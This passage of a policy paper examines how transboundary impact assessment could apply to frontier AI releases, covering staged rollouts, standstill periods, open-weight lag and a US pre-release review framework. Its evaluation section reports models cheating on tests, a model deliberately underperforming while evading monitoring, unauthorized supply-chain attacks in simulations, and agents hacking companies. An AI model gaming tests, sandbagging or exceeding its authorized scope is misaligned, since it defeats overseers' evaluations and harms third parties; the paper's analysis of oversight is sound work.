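The best-known figures on testing time come from an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), says that the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter and that OpenAI was then preparing to release its o3 model. Those people said testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

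Developers' 2026 announcements give less information about how long outside testers had access. OpenAI says that Astra went through rigorous internal and external testing, and the head of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, described the foundation's results on launch day. OpenAI does not say how long these testers had access. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* mentions that the software company Zapier evaluated the model during early access, but gives no dates. Without the length of access, it is impossible to tell whether the short testing windows of 2025 were exceptional or have become normal.

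Model identifiers may be indirect evidence of how long developers test a final version before release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* gives the model an identifier ending in the date 1 November 2025, and the company launched the model on 24 November. If the date is when Anthropic fixed the final version, about three weeks were left to test that exact version. But this reading of the date is a guess, and OpenAI's identifier for one version of GPT-4o ends in that version's release date, 20 November 2024.

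Partner testing can last much longer. EvoLink's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Release Date* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reported that on 12 August 2026 Google was still testing Gemini 3.5 Pro with partners and had not set a public release date. Gemini 3.5 Flash had been generally available for twelve weeks by then. Astra's postponement also suggests that developers can delay a release when they have a strong enough reason.

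An assessor would need to know how long testers had the model, which version they received, what access they had, and whether the developer changed the model afterwards. Two weeks with a nearly final model, with safeguards switched off and enough computing power to run long tasks, could reveal more than two months with a chat window like the one the public uses.

### Release in several steps

A single release date omits some of the most important decisions about access to a model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available to a strictly limited group in early April 2026. About nine weeks later, on 9 June, it launched two successors built on the same underlying model: Mythos 5, which was restricted, and Fable 5, which was for general use. Fable 5's safeguards route queries on some dangerous topics to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic suspended access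 to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July.

One could reasonably date the arrival of this level of capability to April, June or July. A rule triggered by general release would have missed Mythos Preview during the weeks when selected organizations were using it. It would also have missed Mythos 5, even though that model had looser safeguards than Fable 5. The most capable version may never reach the public, so an assessment triggered by public availability would examine the safer product.

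OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 in stages. In June 2026 it gave the Sol, Terra and Luna models to a small group of trusted partners and promised general availability within weeks, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol And New Model Family*. OpenAI released them in the API on 9 July, so the limited stage lasted between nine and 38 days. In ChatGPT, only paying users could use Sol at first. On 7 August OpenAI offered approved security professionals GPT-5.6 Cyber, trained for work such as testing whether an attack on a system would succeed.

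OpenAI released Astra to selected organizations on 3 September and promised access to paying ChatGPT users and API customers in the following days. It limited the initial release so that businesses could fix weaknesses first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The version released that day refused advanced requests such as writing a working demonstration of an attack, but OpenAI planned to give approved users less restrictive safeguards in the coming weeks. For some capabilities, the greatest risk would therefore come after the public launch, when those users could do more with the same model.

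Outside access starts with the limited release, so that is the more sensible trigger for any duty that depends on release. A duty triggered then would still not cover accidents during testing.

### Updates and replacement

Developers keep changing a model after its launch, often under the same name. OpenAI revised GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 to give clearer answers, and in October it made the GPT-6 model for free users more concise and less flattering. Neither change sounds dangerous, but a change to a model's safeguards could affect a security assessment even if the weights stayed the same. Anthropic, for example, altered Fable 5's biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

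Developers can replace a model in their own products within six months of launch. Anthropic removed Opus 4.1 from its app after 164 days. OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT after 173 days and plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol after 167, with some exceptions. It also removed GPT-5.4 from its coding tool, Codex, after 179 days for users signed in with ChatGPT. Customers may not choose the new model themselves. Releasebot reports that from 15 December 2026, Google will automatically send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon.

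A model can remain available after it is replaced. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from its apps, it left API access unchanged, and it will keep GPT-5.6 Sol available to approved security professionals. An assessment finished after a model's successor is released could therefore still apply to a model in use.

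## Where the two timelines conflict, and whether that is a problem

The claim that frontier AI moves too fast for transboundary assessment combines four complaints: the procedure takes longer than a model remains its developer's latest, the facts other governments need do not yet exist when notice is due, the model changes while those governments study it, and cases pile up because new ones arrive before old ones end. Each has some truth, but the lack of facts is the hardest to deal with because starting earlier makes it worse. Whether any of this justifies changing the procedure depends mostly on what is lost by waiting, and therefore on which rivals also have to wait.

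### A wait longer than the model's time at the top

OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026. If the United States had notified other governments that day and given them the six months that the 2001 articles allow, they would have had until 26 December 2026 to respond.

| Date in 2026 | Days since notice | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 0 | Limited release of GPT-5.6, and the imagined notice |
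| 9 July | 13 | General release of GPT-5.6 |
| 3 September | 69 | GPT-6 Astra |
| 17 November | 144 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 23 December | 180 | Planned retirement of GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT |
| 26 December | 183 | End of the period for replies |

In early December, the other governments would still have had about three weeks to comment on a model that OpenAI had already superseded twice.

These launches took place without a standstill, but a standstill on GPT-5.6 would presumably have applied to its successors too. If the United States had sent notice of each successor on the day it actually launched, GPT-5.6 could have come out on 26 December, GPT-6 Astra on 3 March 2027 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 May. Those dates are 67 and 75 days apart, almost the same as the gaps between the notices. Applying the wait to every model would delay the series by six months, but each model would remain the latest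 for about as long as before.

This would leave the public always using models six months behind those it could have had. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Six months therefore corresponds to about seven points, slightly less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Developers might also skip some releases. With GPT-6 Astra already working in-house, OpenAI might not have launched GPT-5.6 in December. There would then be fewer cases, with bigger jumps in capability between them.

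### Facts that do not exist yet

Article 8 of the *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* requires only the "available" technical information, so a notice with large gaps can be lawful, though it may not be very useful.

A model's overall ability is fairly predictable. A line rising 14 points a year from the 137 points of o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, reaches about 164 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. (This makes forecasting look slightly easier than it was, since the rate of 14 points comes from models released after o1-mini.)

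Dangerous abilities are much harder to predict from the overall score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) places it below the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Astra scored only four points higher but crossed that threshold. A foreign government could not have used an accurate forecast of the overall score to tell which of the two models could break into well-protected systems.

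Sometimes a model becomes dangerous only after pretraining. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that every gain came from post-training. The new model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A notice that described only the pretraining run would have been identical for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

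Even tests on a finished model can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and gave to some of its staff. In use, the model failed in ways that the pre-release tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. This complaint is therefore well founded, and it applies to a developer's own safety review as much as to a foreign government's.

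### Changes during the review

People who tested GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol before launch complained that the models got stuck in loops and abandoned tasks. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had changed the models substantially in the last three to four days, and that some reviewers had missed this (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). If reviewers with early access can judge an outdated version, a government with six months to reply almost certainly would. OpenAI planned to change GPT-5.6 after its limited release, which it intended to use to find out where its safeguards blocked legitimate work.

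Developers make late changes partly because nothing stops them. A standstill would give them a reason to settle on a version before submitting it and to save later improvements for the next model. Safety fixes would need an exception, because it would be perverse to make a developer wait for foreign replies before closing a loophole in its safeguards. The rules would have to let developers tighten safeguards immediately but require a new notice before they loosen them. Some changes do both, and someone would have to decide how to classify them.

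Power plants and mines also change during assessment, and consultation exists partly to change them. For example, the British dredging area shrank after an Espoo procedure. Changes to a model are a problem only when the other governments do not hear about them in time to respond, which makes this the easiest of the four complaints to deal with.

### Open cases and actual work

The average number of open cases equals the number of new cases per month multiplied by the number of months each one lasts. If the procedure takes twelve months, a developer that releases a model every two months has an average of 0.5 × 12 = 6 cases open at once.

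The actual release dates give similar results. The formula uses average gaps between releases rather than medians. Between August 2025 and November 2026, the average gap was 67 days for OpenAI's best models and 58 days for Anthropic's. Segreto counted a flagship release every eight days across seven developers in the first half of 2026.

| Releases covered | 30-day case | 6-month case | 12-month case | 18-month case |
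|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's best models | 0.4 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Anthropic's best models | 0.5 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Flagships of seven developers | 4 | 23 | 46 | 68 |

Forty-six open cases may be manageable, because the workload depends on how many cases arrive and how much effort each one takes, not on how many are open at once. A file that sits on a desk for eleven months counts as open but takes up no one's time. If every review took ten people two weeks, 46 reviews a year would need about 21 full-time staff, whether the deadline was one month or twelve. A shorter deadline would reduce the number of open cases without reducing the work, and would leave less time to spread it out when several models arrived together.

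Twenty-one specialists is a feasible number for a large country. Rasser (2026) says in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has roughly 30 staff and has conducted more than 40 evaluations. Most governments have nothing comparable. The Asian-African legal body now called AALCO raised the same worry about a draft rule on rivers that gave states six months to reply. It found the period reasonable but warned that many states might lack the necessary resources and technology. A shorter period would therefore be hardest on the states with the fewest experts, unless they can share the work.

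### Starting the clock at pretraining

All this assumes that notice goes out around the time of release. If it went out when pretraining began, much of the waiting could happen while the developer was still building the model.

GPT-6.2 Astra gives a rough idea of how much time this would save. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, lists the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it knows little about the world, as 18 May 2026. OpenAI released the model 183 days later. If the United States had sent notice on 18 May, a six-month procedure would have ended on 18 November, one day after the launch, and a twelve-month procedure would have ended about six months after it. The cutoff is only a crude guide to when pretraining began, since OpenAI could have started the run earlier or built the model on an older one.

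Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a company could disclose at this stage:

- the expected start and end of training
- the computation and the location of the chips
- the kinds of data, such as whether they include biological sequences
- the expected level of capability and any risk threshold the model may approach
- who will test the model, and how many weeks they will have

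Companies already have this information, so Belfield expects the extra paperwork to cost little compared with the training run. He also expects early notice to help testing institutes have staff available when training ends. Some details, including release dates, may be too commercially sensitive to publish, so a company could share them only with governments.

Even with an early start, the evidence on hacking ability, autonomous behaviour and safeguards would come late. In the GPT-6.2 example, OpenAI was still making substantial changes within four days of launch. Because late material does not restart the comment period, other governments would have had between one and five days with the final version before the period ended. The state of origin could meet every deadline without consulting anyone about the most important facts. An early start therefore removes most of the scheduling conflict,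 but other governments would still need a second, shorter comment period once the test results exist.

### The argument for changing the procedure

The usual argument is that the assessment procedure must change because developers release models quickly, transboundary assessment is slow, and waiting does more harm than it prevents. The release dates and the treaty periods support the first two premises, but the third is far less certain. The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the pace of releases cannot change. Without it, one could accept all three premises and conclude that developers should slow down.

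There is little evidence on how much harm waiting would prevent. In June and September 2026, Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked US adults about cyber incidents and found no detectable increase since Claude Fable 5 launched in June. This is only weak evidence that delaying the release would have prevented no harm, because the polls cover just three months and a survey of individuals would largely miss attacks on companies and public services. Fable 5 also had safeguards for dangerous topics, so the result may not apply to models without them. The polls are even weaker evidence about rare disasters, which are a major reason to assess frontier models.

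The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that, since 2024, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, has doubled every 5.7 months. A six-month period for replies would therefore hold back roughly one doubling. This delay could be valuable if companies used it to fix their systems, but it would achieve much less if they waited too.

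### Whether developers could slow down

One objection is that developers choose their own pace. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for extra safety tests, held GPT-5.6 back from the public for 13 days at the US government's request, and paused some training after its agents hacked other companies. There is no technical reason a new flagship must come out every 67 days. On this view, it makes little sense to object that a standstill causes delay, because a standstill is meant to cause delay.

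In 2025 an open letter called for a moratorium on superintelligence, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatories. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has a similar aim. Support for a slower pace has also spread to AI companies. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

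In late July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. In September a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) urged developers to negotiate a common limit on their pace that outsiders could verify. Pachocki argued the same month that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

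A developer that wants to slow down may not be able to do so alone. Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all developers slow down, but any company or country that slows down alone risks losing. This is a reason against voluntary restraint by one company, but also a reason for a standstill that binds every developer, since none would then gain by refusing to wait.

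Still, these appeals offer only limited support for transboundary assessment. They are mostly about training ever more capable models and letting AI automate research, and none includes a request for time for foreign governments to comment. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the July statement does not even call for a pause, only for the tools to control the pace. During a standstill on release, a developer could keep training and use the unreleased model to build the next one. But the appeals do show that the current pace is a choice, which weakens the argument that only the assessment procedure can change.

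### How much ground a delayed developer would lose

A more practical objection to waiting is that rivals would catch up. The main worry is foreign developers outside the system, especially Chinese ones, which publish the weights of many of their best models. Companies in the same country would all face the same standstill. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, launched their best September models two days apart, and the models scored within two points of each other on Epoch AI's index. Delaying only one company would have hurt it badly, but delaying both equally would have left their order unchanged.

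The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough measure of how long the leaders can wait without losing their lead. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026 on its index of overall capability, up from an earlier estimate of three months. The lag looks larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in this area, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

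The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short cyber tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. Its internal tests had shown a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the closed models' lead may be shrinking. AISI also warns that open-weight models may not match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The US testing body CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models.

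A six-month standstill would outlast an overall lead of about four months, so a foreign rival outside the system could release a model of similar overall ability two months before the delayed one. In cybersecurity, the standstill would use up all or nearly all of a lead of six to seven months. A 30-day wait would use up about a quarter of the overall lead and roughly a sixth of the cybersecurity lead.

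This calculation probably overstates the loss. A developer that has to wait can keep improving its model, so it loses customers and revenue sooner than technical skill. Delaying the leading model would also slow rivals if they rely heavily on distillation, which means training a model on the output of another developer's model. Pachocki says that OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning partly to prevent distillation.

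Foreign rivals sometimes delay wider release too. Axios reports that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, although it also describes Chinese developers as moving ahead while some US companies slow down. If China joined the same procedure, its developers would also have to wait, and most of this objection would disappear.

Unplanned delays can be worse for a developer than planned ones. Anthropic's 18-day suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June is an example. The US Commerce Department had told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide the models to any foreign person, and the company saw no way to comply except to switch them off for everyone. Rasser argues that a scheduled 30-day review before release would have been less of a burden, because it could overlap with the developer's own tests and customers could plan for it. That is plausible, since customers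 would not yet have projects that depended on the models. It suggests comparing a standstill both with no delay and with the sudden interventions that governments make when they have no procedure.

### Keeping tools from defenders

Delay also withholds useful tools. When the US government asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI objected that such restrictions should not become the norm because they keep the best tools from "cyber defenders, and global partners who need them". Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for training much more capable models quickly. Kahn points out that this argument is circular, because the proposed remedy for the dangers of powerful AI is even more powerful AI.

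The open-weight lag makes this objection stronger. AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, since defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Suppose all access to a closed model had to wait six months, while rivals kept to their own schedule. Using Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, defenders would have at most about a month's head start. Using AISI's lower figure of four months, attackers would get a comparable model two months before defenders.

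Defence does not always require the newest model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But slow defenders need a head start more than attackers do. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the article, notes that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

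The sensible response is to give defenders access while everyone else waits. Axios reports that OpenAI did something similar through its Daybreak Access program when it launched GPT-6 Astra. A standstill could allow this as a narrow exception, although each additional organization increases the risk of misuse or theft. Affected states would also care whose hospitals and banks were given access. OpenAI shared the names of its GPT-5.6 partners with the US government, but a neighbouring state asked to wait six months would reasonably want access for its own defenders too.

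### Other builders were in a hurry too

Companies that build dams and pipelines also have loans to repay and competitors to beat, but international law still requires them to wait for transboundary assessment. Uruguay's haste to build two pulp mills did not excuse it before the International Court of Justice. If urgency were a valid excuse, almost any developer with an expensive project could use it to avoid waiting.

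AI developers can reply that a delay takes up a larger share of their product's life. Six months is less than two percent of the life of a power plant that runs for thirty years, but it is longer than the 167 days OpenAI plans to keep GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. This difference matters mainly when rivals do not have to wait. If rivals must wait too, the model that would have replaced GPT-5.6 Sol also arrives six months later, and Sol still stays in ChatGPT for 167 days.

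While major foreign developers remain outside the system, a standstill longer than about four months is hard to defend, because it could let them take the lead without keeping the capability off the market. A wait of a month or two with access for defenders is much easier to justify, and the developer could adapt its release schedule. If the main states of origin all accepted the same wait, developers would have a much weaker case for shortening it. Governments would then have to decide how much time they needed to study a model.

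## Expedited assessment with a short fixed window

Expedited assessment keeps the usual steps of notification, study, reply and consultation, but fits them into a short fixed window before each release. The United States already has a similar arrangement for AI. Since June 2026 it has invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before outside partners get them, though other governments have no right to take part. Evaluators working within a few weeks have found serious problems in models and have openly reported what they could not check.

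### Design choices

The length of the window matters little without a rule on what starts it. Thirty days is useful if reviewers have a nearly final model on the first day, but of little use if it arrives three weeks later. The window should therefore start when the complete file arrives, as it did under the River Uruguay treaty.

The rules must also specify who can stop the clock. If nobody can, a developer gains by sending unfavorable results late. If any affected state can stop it at will, the window is no longer fixed. One compromise stops the clock automatically while the developer owes a document or a working model, and otherwise allows a single short extension.

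The wait has to end when the window closes, even if some affected states have not replied. Most countries have no one who could test a model, so requiring a reply from every affected state would give the slowest ministry a veto. Silence need not count as approval, and a state that did not reply should keep its right to object later.

States can review a model simultaneously or one after another. Ten states that each take ten days would need 100 days in sequence but only ten if they worked simultaneously. Reviewing in sequence lets later states build on earlier results, but a short window leaves no time for it. States that test simultaneously will repeat each other's work unless they divide it up beforehand.

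### Urgency and speed in existing treaties

Article 19 of the 1997 UN Watercourses Convention allows a state to start work without the usual standstill when the work is of the utmost urgency to protect public health, public safety or equally important interests. The state must send its neighbours a formal declaration of urgency and the relevant data without delay, and must begin talks promptly if one of them asks. Its duties to use the river equitably and to prevent significant harm still apply. Raising a dyke before a flood would probably qualify. Commercial urgency, such as wanting to open a factory before a competitor, would not.

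A similar exception for AI could cover early access for a hospital that needed a new model to repair software under attack. It would be much harder to justify a general release this way. Article 19 lets the state planning the work declare it urgent. This weakness matters more for AI than for dykes, because a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead has a motive to overuse the exception.

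The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty adopted in 2000, governs cross-border movements of living modified organisms such as genetically modified seeds. The exporter or its government must notify the importing state before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment. From receiving the notice, that state has 90 days to acknowledge it and 270 days to decide. The days it spends waiting for additional information do not count, and it can extend the deadline. Its silence at either stage does not imply consent. The importing state can also prohibit the shipment, which gives it more power than an affected state has in consultation.

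Under the protocol's simplified procedure, an importing state can announce in advance that certain shipments may arrive at the same time as the notice, or exempt some imports from the procedure altogether, provided it ensures that adequate safety measures apply. This is a better model for faster assessment than article 19 because the state at risk chooses where it can accept less time. A government could, for example, waive its review of AI models below an agreed level of hacking ability. But a seed shipment goes to one country, which can decide for itself. Someone with access to an AI model in one country can attack computers in another, so one government's waiver could not accept the risk on behalf of the others.

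### Shorter environmental reviews in the United States

The United States has tried to shorten its domestic assessments with deadlines. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. Full environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. In June 2023 Congress set limits of two years for a full statement and one year for the shorter "environmental assessment", and also capped page counts. These deadlines are fairly flexible. An agency can extend them after consulting the applicant, and if the agency misses a deadline, the applicant can ask a court to set a new one.

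The Interior Department went much further in April 2025. Relying on the president's declaration of an energy emergency, it adopted procedures for energy and mineral projects meant to finish the shorter assessment in about 14 days and a full statement in about 28. The first project to use them was the Velvet-Wood uranium and vanadium mine in Utah, which the department approved after an 11-day review. The department said the project would disturb only three new acres because the site had been mined before. The review shows that officials can work very fast when little about a project is new, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast they could assess an unfamiliar hazard.

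There is little evidence on how good these fast reviews are, and court cases are an increasingly poor guide. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges must defer substantially to agencies on how much detail a review needs. A 14-day assessment could therefore survive a lawsuit because the judges deferred to the agency, even if it wasn't thorough.

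Expedited procedures save time partly by giving outsiders less time to comment. The emergency procedure for full statements leaves about ten days for public comment. In a transboundary procedure the outsiders are the affected states, so shortening the procedure could easily remove the part that exists for their benefit.

### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, on 2 June 2026. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are covered, with the help of a classified test of cyber capabilities.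 The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered five days would still comply. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help design a pathogen. In one respect the order is stricter than a rule about public launches, because the window comes before the limited release, when no outside organization is using the model.

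An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the White House postponed the signing by two weeks because industry feared overregulation. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly wanted 14 days, although the website Tech Jacks Solutions notes that the White House had not confirmed this. The 30-day window looks like a political compromise rather than an estimate of how long testing takes.

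The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the order could leave gaps if developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to identify the risks. It also noted that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers. That danger would grow with each additional government that received them.

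### What is known about the framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day the administration presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies, which agreed to it. The administration did not publish it.

Nolan (2026) compiles the framework's reported terms in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either criterion. Developers should submit a version as close to launch as possible. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees have limited access to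 it. The limit on employee access is unusual because most proposals do not restrict how a company uses an unreleased model internally.

Asking for a nearly finished model gives reviewers more of the facts they need, but they then find any faults shortly before launch, when the developer has the least time to fix them.

Open-weight models are outside the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework expressly avoids restricting open models after their release, and quotes an adviser who calls it a "pre-release cooperation mechanism". This gap is strange because a check before release matters more for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

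The secrecy has drawn opposition at home. In early September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a left-right coalition that wanted the text published. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who has seen it.

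Little is known about how the government has used the framework. The NSA has a central role in the testing, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). A foreign government therefore cannot readily tell whether a given model has been reviewed or what the reviewers found.

The public knows more about the limited release of GPT-5.6, which came before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the administration had never previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began by giving access to around 20 organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The US testing body CAISI was reportedly reviewing the models at the time (Quartz, 2026). By 8 July, 12 days after the limited release,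 the administration had cleared a broad launch.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its restraint as voluntary. Critics question how voluntary it was, because the government had just used export controls to force Anthropic's best models offline. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes an involuntary preapproval regime.

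The standstill in the 2001 articles applies only if there is an authorization that the state can delay. If the critics are right, a foreign government could argue that clearing GPT-5.6 was such an authorization, and that the United States should have notified other states first. The critics do not discuss this implication, and the argument would still have to overcome the other difficulties of applying the articles to software.

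### A window for one government

The executive order would let the United States accept a foreign government as a trusted partner, but it gives no foreign government a right to that status. Conner raises the more serious possibility that the unpublished framework may bar a developer from sharing a covered model with any other government. The national procedure would then obstruct an international one.

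Anthropic did not give the UK institute, AISI, access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September, although similar US bodies had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relies on the Financial Times. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's reasons are not known, so it is unclear whether the framework was at fault. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same week. Access for one of the best-equipped foreign governments thus seems to have depended on which company made the model.

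Other states have asked for a place in the process. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wants strategic partners included so that countries apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that unpredictable and protectionist US policy obstructs cooperation on shared risks.

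Joint review is technically possible. According to AISI, the British and American institutes published two joint pre-release evaluations in late 2024, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. In July 2026 the two governments also assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But joint review is easiest between two close allies with experienced testers.

### What evaluators achieve in a few weeks

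METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, which is almost exactly the length of the American window. METR used the time to judge whether the model, or modest further development of it, could pose certain serious risks. It did not assess the model's alignment, its usefulness for biological or chemical weapons, other misuse or its ability to persuade, so four weeks of work by a capable team left out much of what a foreign government would ask about.

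METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol went less well, even though OpenAI provided good access, including a version without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. METR tries to estimate the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model fails half the time. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got three very different results, depending on how it treated these attempts.

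| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the test |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based largely on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the general trend. An extra month with the same tasks might not have helped much, because the evaluators needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, and someone has to build those before the window opens. Cheating is a common problem, and AISI found it in all of its own cyber evaluations.

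METR also noted that no ordinary test before release, however long, can establish whether a later model that misbehaves less often has improved or has learned to hide its misbehaviour from the monitoring system. Telling these apart takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) supports this concern, reporting that when OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring in tests, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found Astra better aligned than Sol overall, but a low score on a test of a dangerous ability is now weaker evidence that a model lacks that ability.

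Some findings are published only after the decision. On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's launch, AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's launch-day summary had described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. AISI and OpenAI used different tests, so both results can be correct. AISI may also have known its result before publishing it. But a government relying on the public record on launch day would have seen only the developer's more favourable finding, which is a good reason to have a second tester.

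### Thirty days with twenty affected states

Suppose the United States is the state of origin, twenty other states are affected, and three of them have institutes that can test a frontier model. The following timetable is about as efficient as one could hope for.

| Day | Task |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer delivers the model and safety file, and the United States notifies all twenty states |
| 1–4 | The states accept confidentiality terms, and the three institutes get secure access |
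| 5–16 | The institutes test the model while the other states read the file |
| 17–19 | The institutes write a joint report |
| 20–23 | All twenty governments reply |
| 24–27 | Consultation, during which the developer proposes fixes |
| 28–29 | The institutes check the fixes |
| 30 | The United States decides and gives reasons |

Access to the file is the first step to fail, within four days, because twenty governments would have to agree on who may see it, how to protect trade secrets, and what happens if someone leaks it. In the Espoo procedures, notification and response alone usually took a month or two, for projects with far fewer secrets. States that started negotiating terms on day 0 would probably still be negotiating on day 30. Governments could solve this by signing one set of terms before any model arrived, but the window would then depend on an agreement that took much longer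 to reach.

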